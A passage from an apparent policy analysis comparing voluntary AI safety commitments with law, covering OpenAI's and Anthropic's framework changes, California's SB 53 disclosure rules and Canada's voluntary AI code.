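Companies have also weakened their commitments openly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework, and instead addresses it through usage rules and monitoring for misuse.

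Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a 2023 commitment to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. The company would now consider a delay mainly if it believed it was leading AI development and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's stated reasons were that tests hadn't given clear enough answers about risk, that governments had become less interested in regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors carried on. The new version also added some commitments, including regular public risk reports and a roadmap with published safety goals.

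Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The promise was valuable because it applied even when keeping it would hurt Anthropic's business. Under its own framework, Google can also consider what competitors have released. Three of the leading developers can now loosen their safety policies because of what the others do, and each can cite the other two as justification.

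SB 53 makes such changes easier to see, because a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the developer doesn't have to keep the stricter rule, and it can put its most ambitious promises in a document the law doesn't cover. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so dropping the promise to stop didn't require changing the framework that the law covers.

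### Are voluntary codes worth having?

The best argument for voluntary codes is speed. Canada's code took less than two months from consultation to launch, while the AI bill spent two and a half years in Parliament and never became law. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2024) gives the minister a suggested answer that opens with a general commitment to safe AI and then turns to the code's practices, which firms could adopt immediately.

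Codes are also easier to correct than laws. A legislature that listed required safeguards in 2023 would probably have covered watermarks at length and left out AI agents escaping from a test environment. A code can also serve as a trial for later legislation. The most persuasive example is California, which made frontier safety frameworks compulsory after companies had been writing them voluntarily for about two years. Lawmakers could therefore see what a framework looked like and that companies were able to produce one.

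The first argument against voluntary codes is that developers can choose not to sign them. The best-known developers did not sign Canada's code, but a law would have covered them whether or not they liked the terms.

The second problem is that a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment with almost no consequences, so the commitment works well only while it is easy to keep. Anthropic replaced the industry's best-known commitment with a weaker one without breaking any law, and any competitor could give the same reasons for doing so.

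Critics also say that codes delay laws by letting governments appear to be acting. The Canadian evidence is mixed. Nothing suggests that the code caused the bill to fail, but officials did prepare the minister to cite the code to reassure Canadians about AI. Without a code to cite, the government might have felt more pressure to reintroduce a bill.

A voluntary code is a good first step but a poor long-term substitute for law. The Canadian code was reasonable in September 2023 as a stopgap until a law expected within a few years. More than three years later, it is still in use without that law, a role it was not designed for. The department could fix some of the code's weaknesses cheaply and without legislation by publishing an address for complaints, asking signatories to renew their commitment every year, and listing those that leave, with their reasons.
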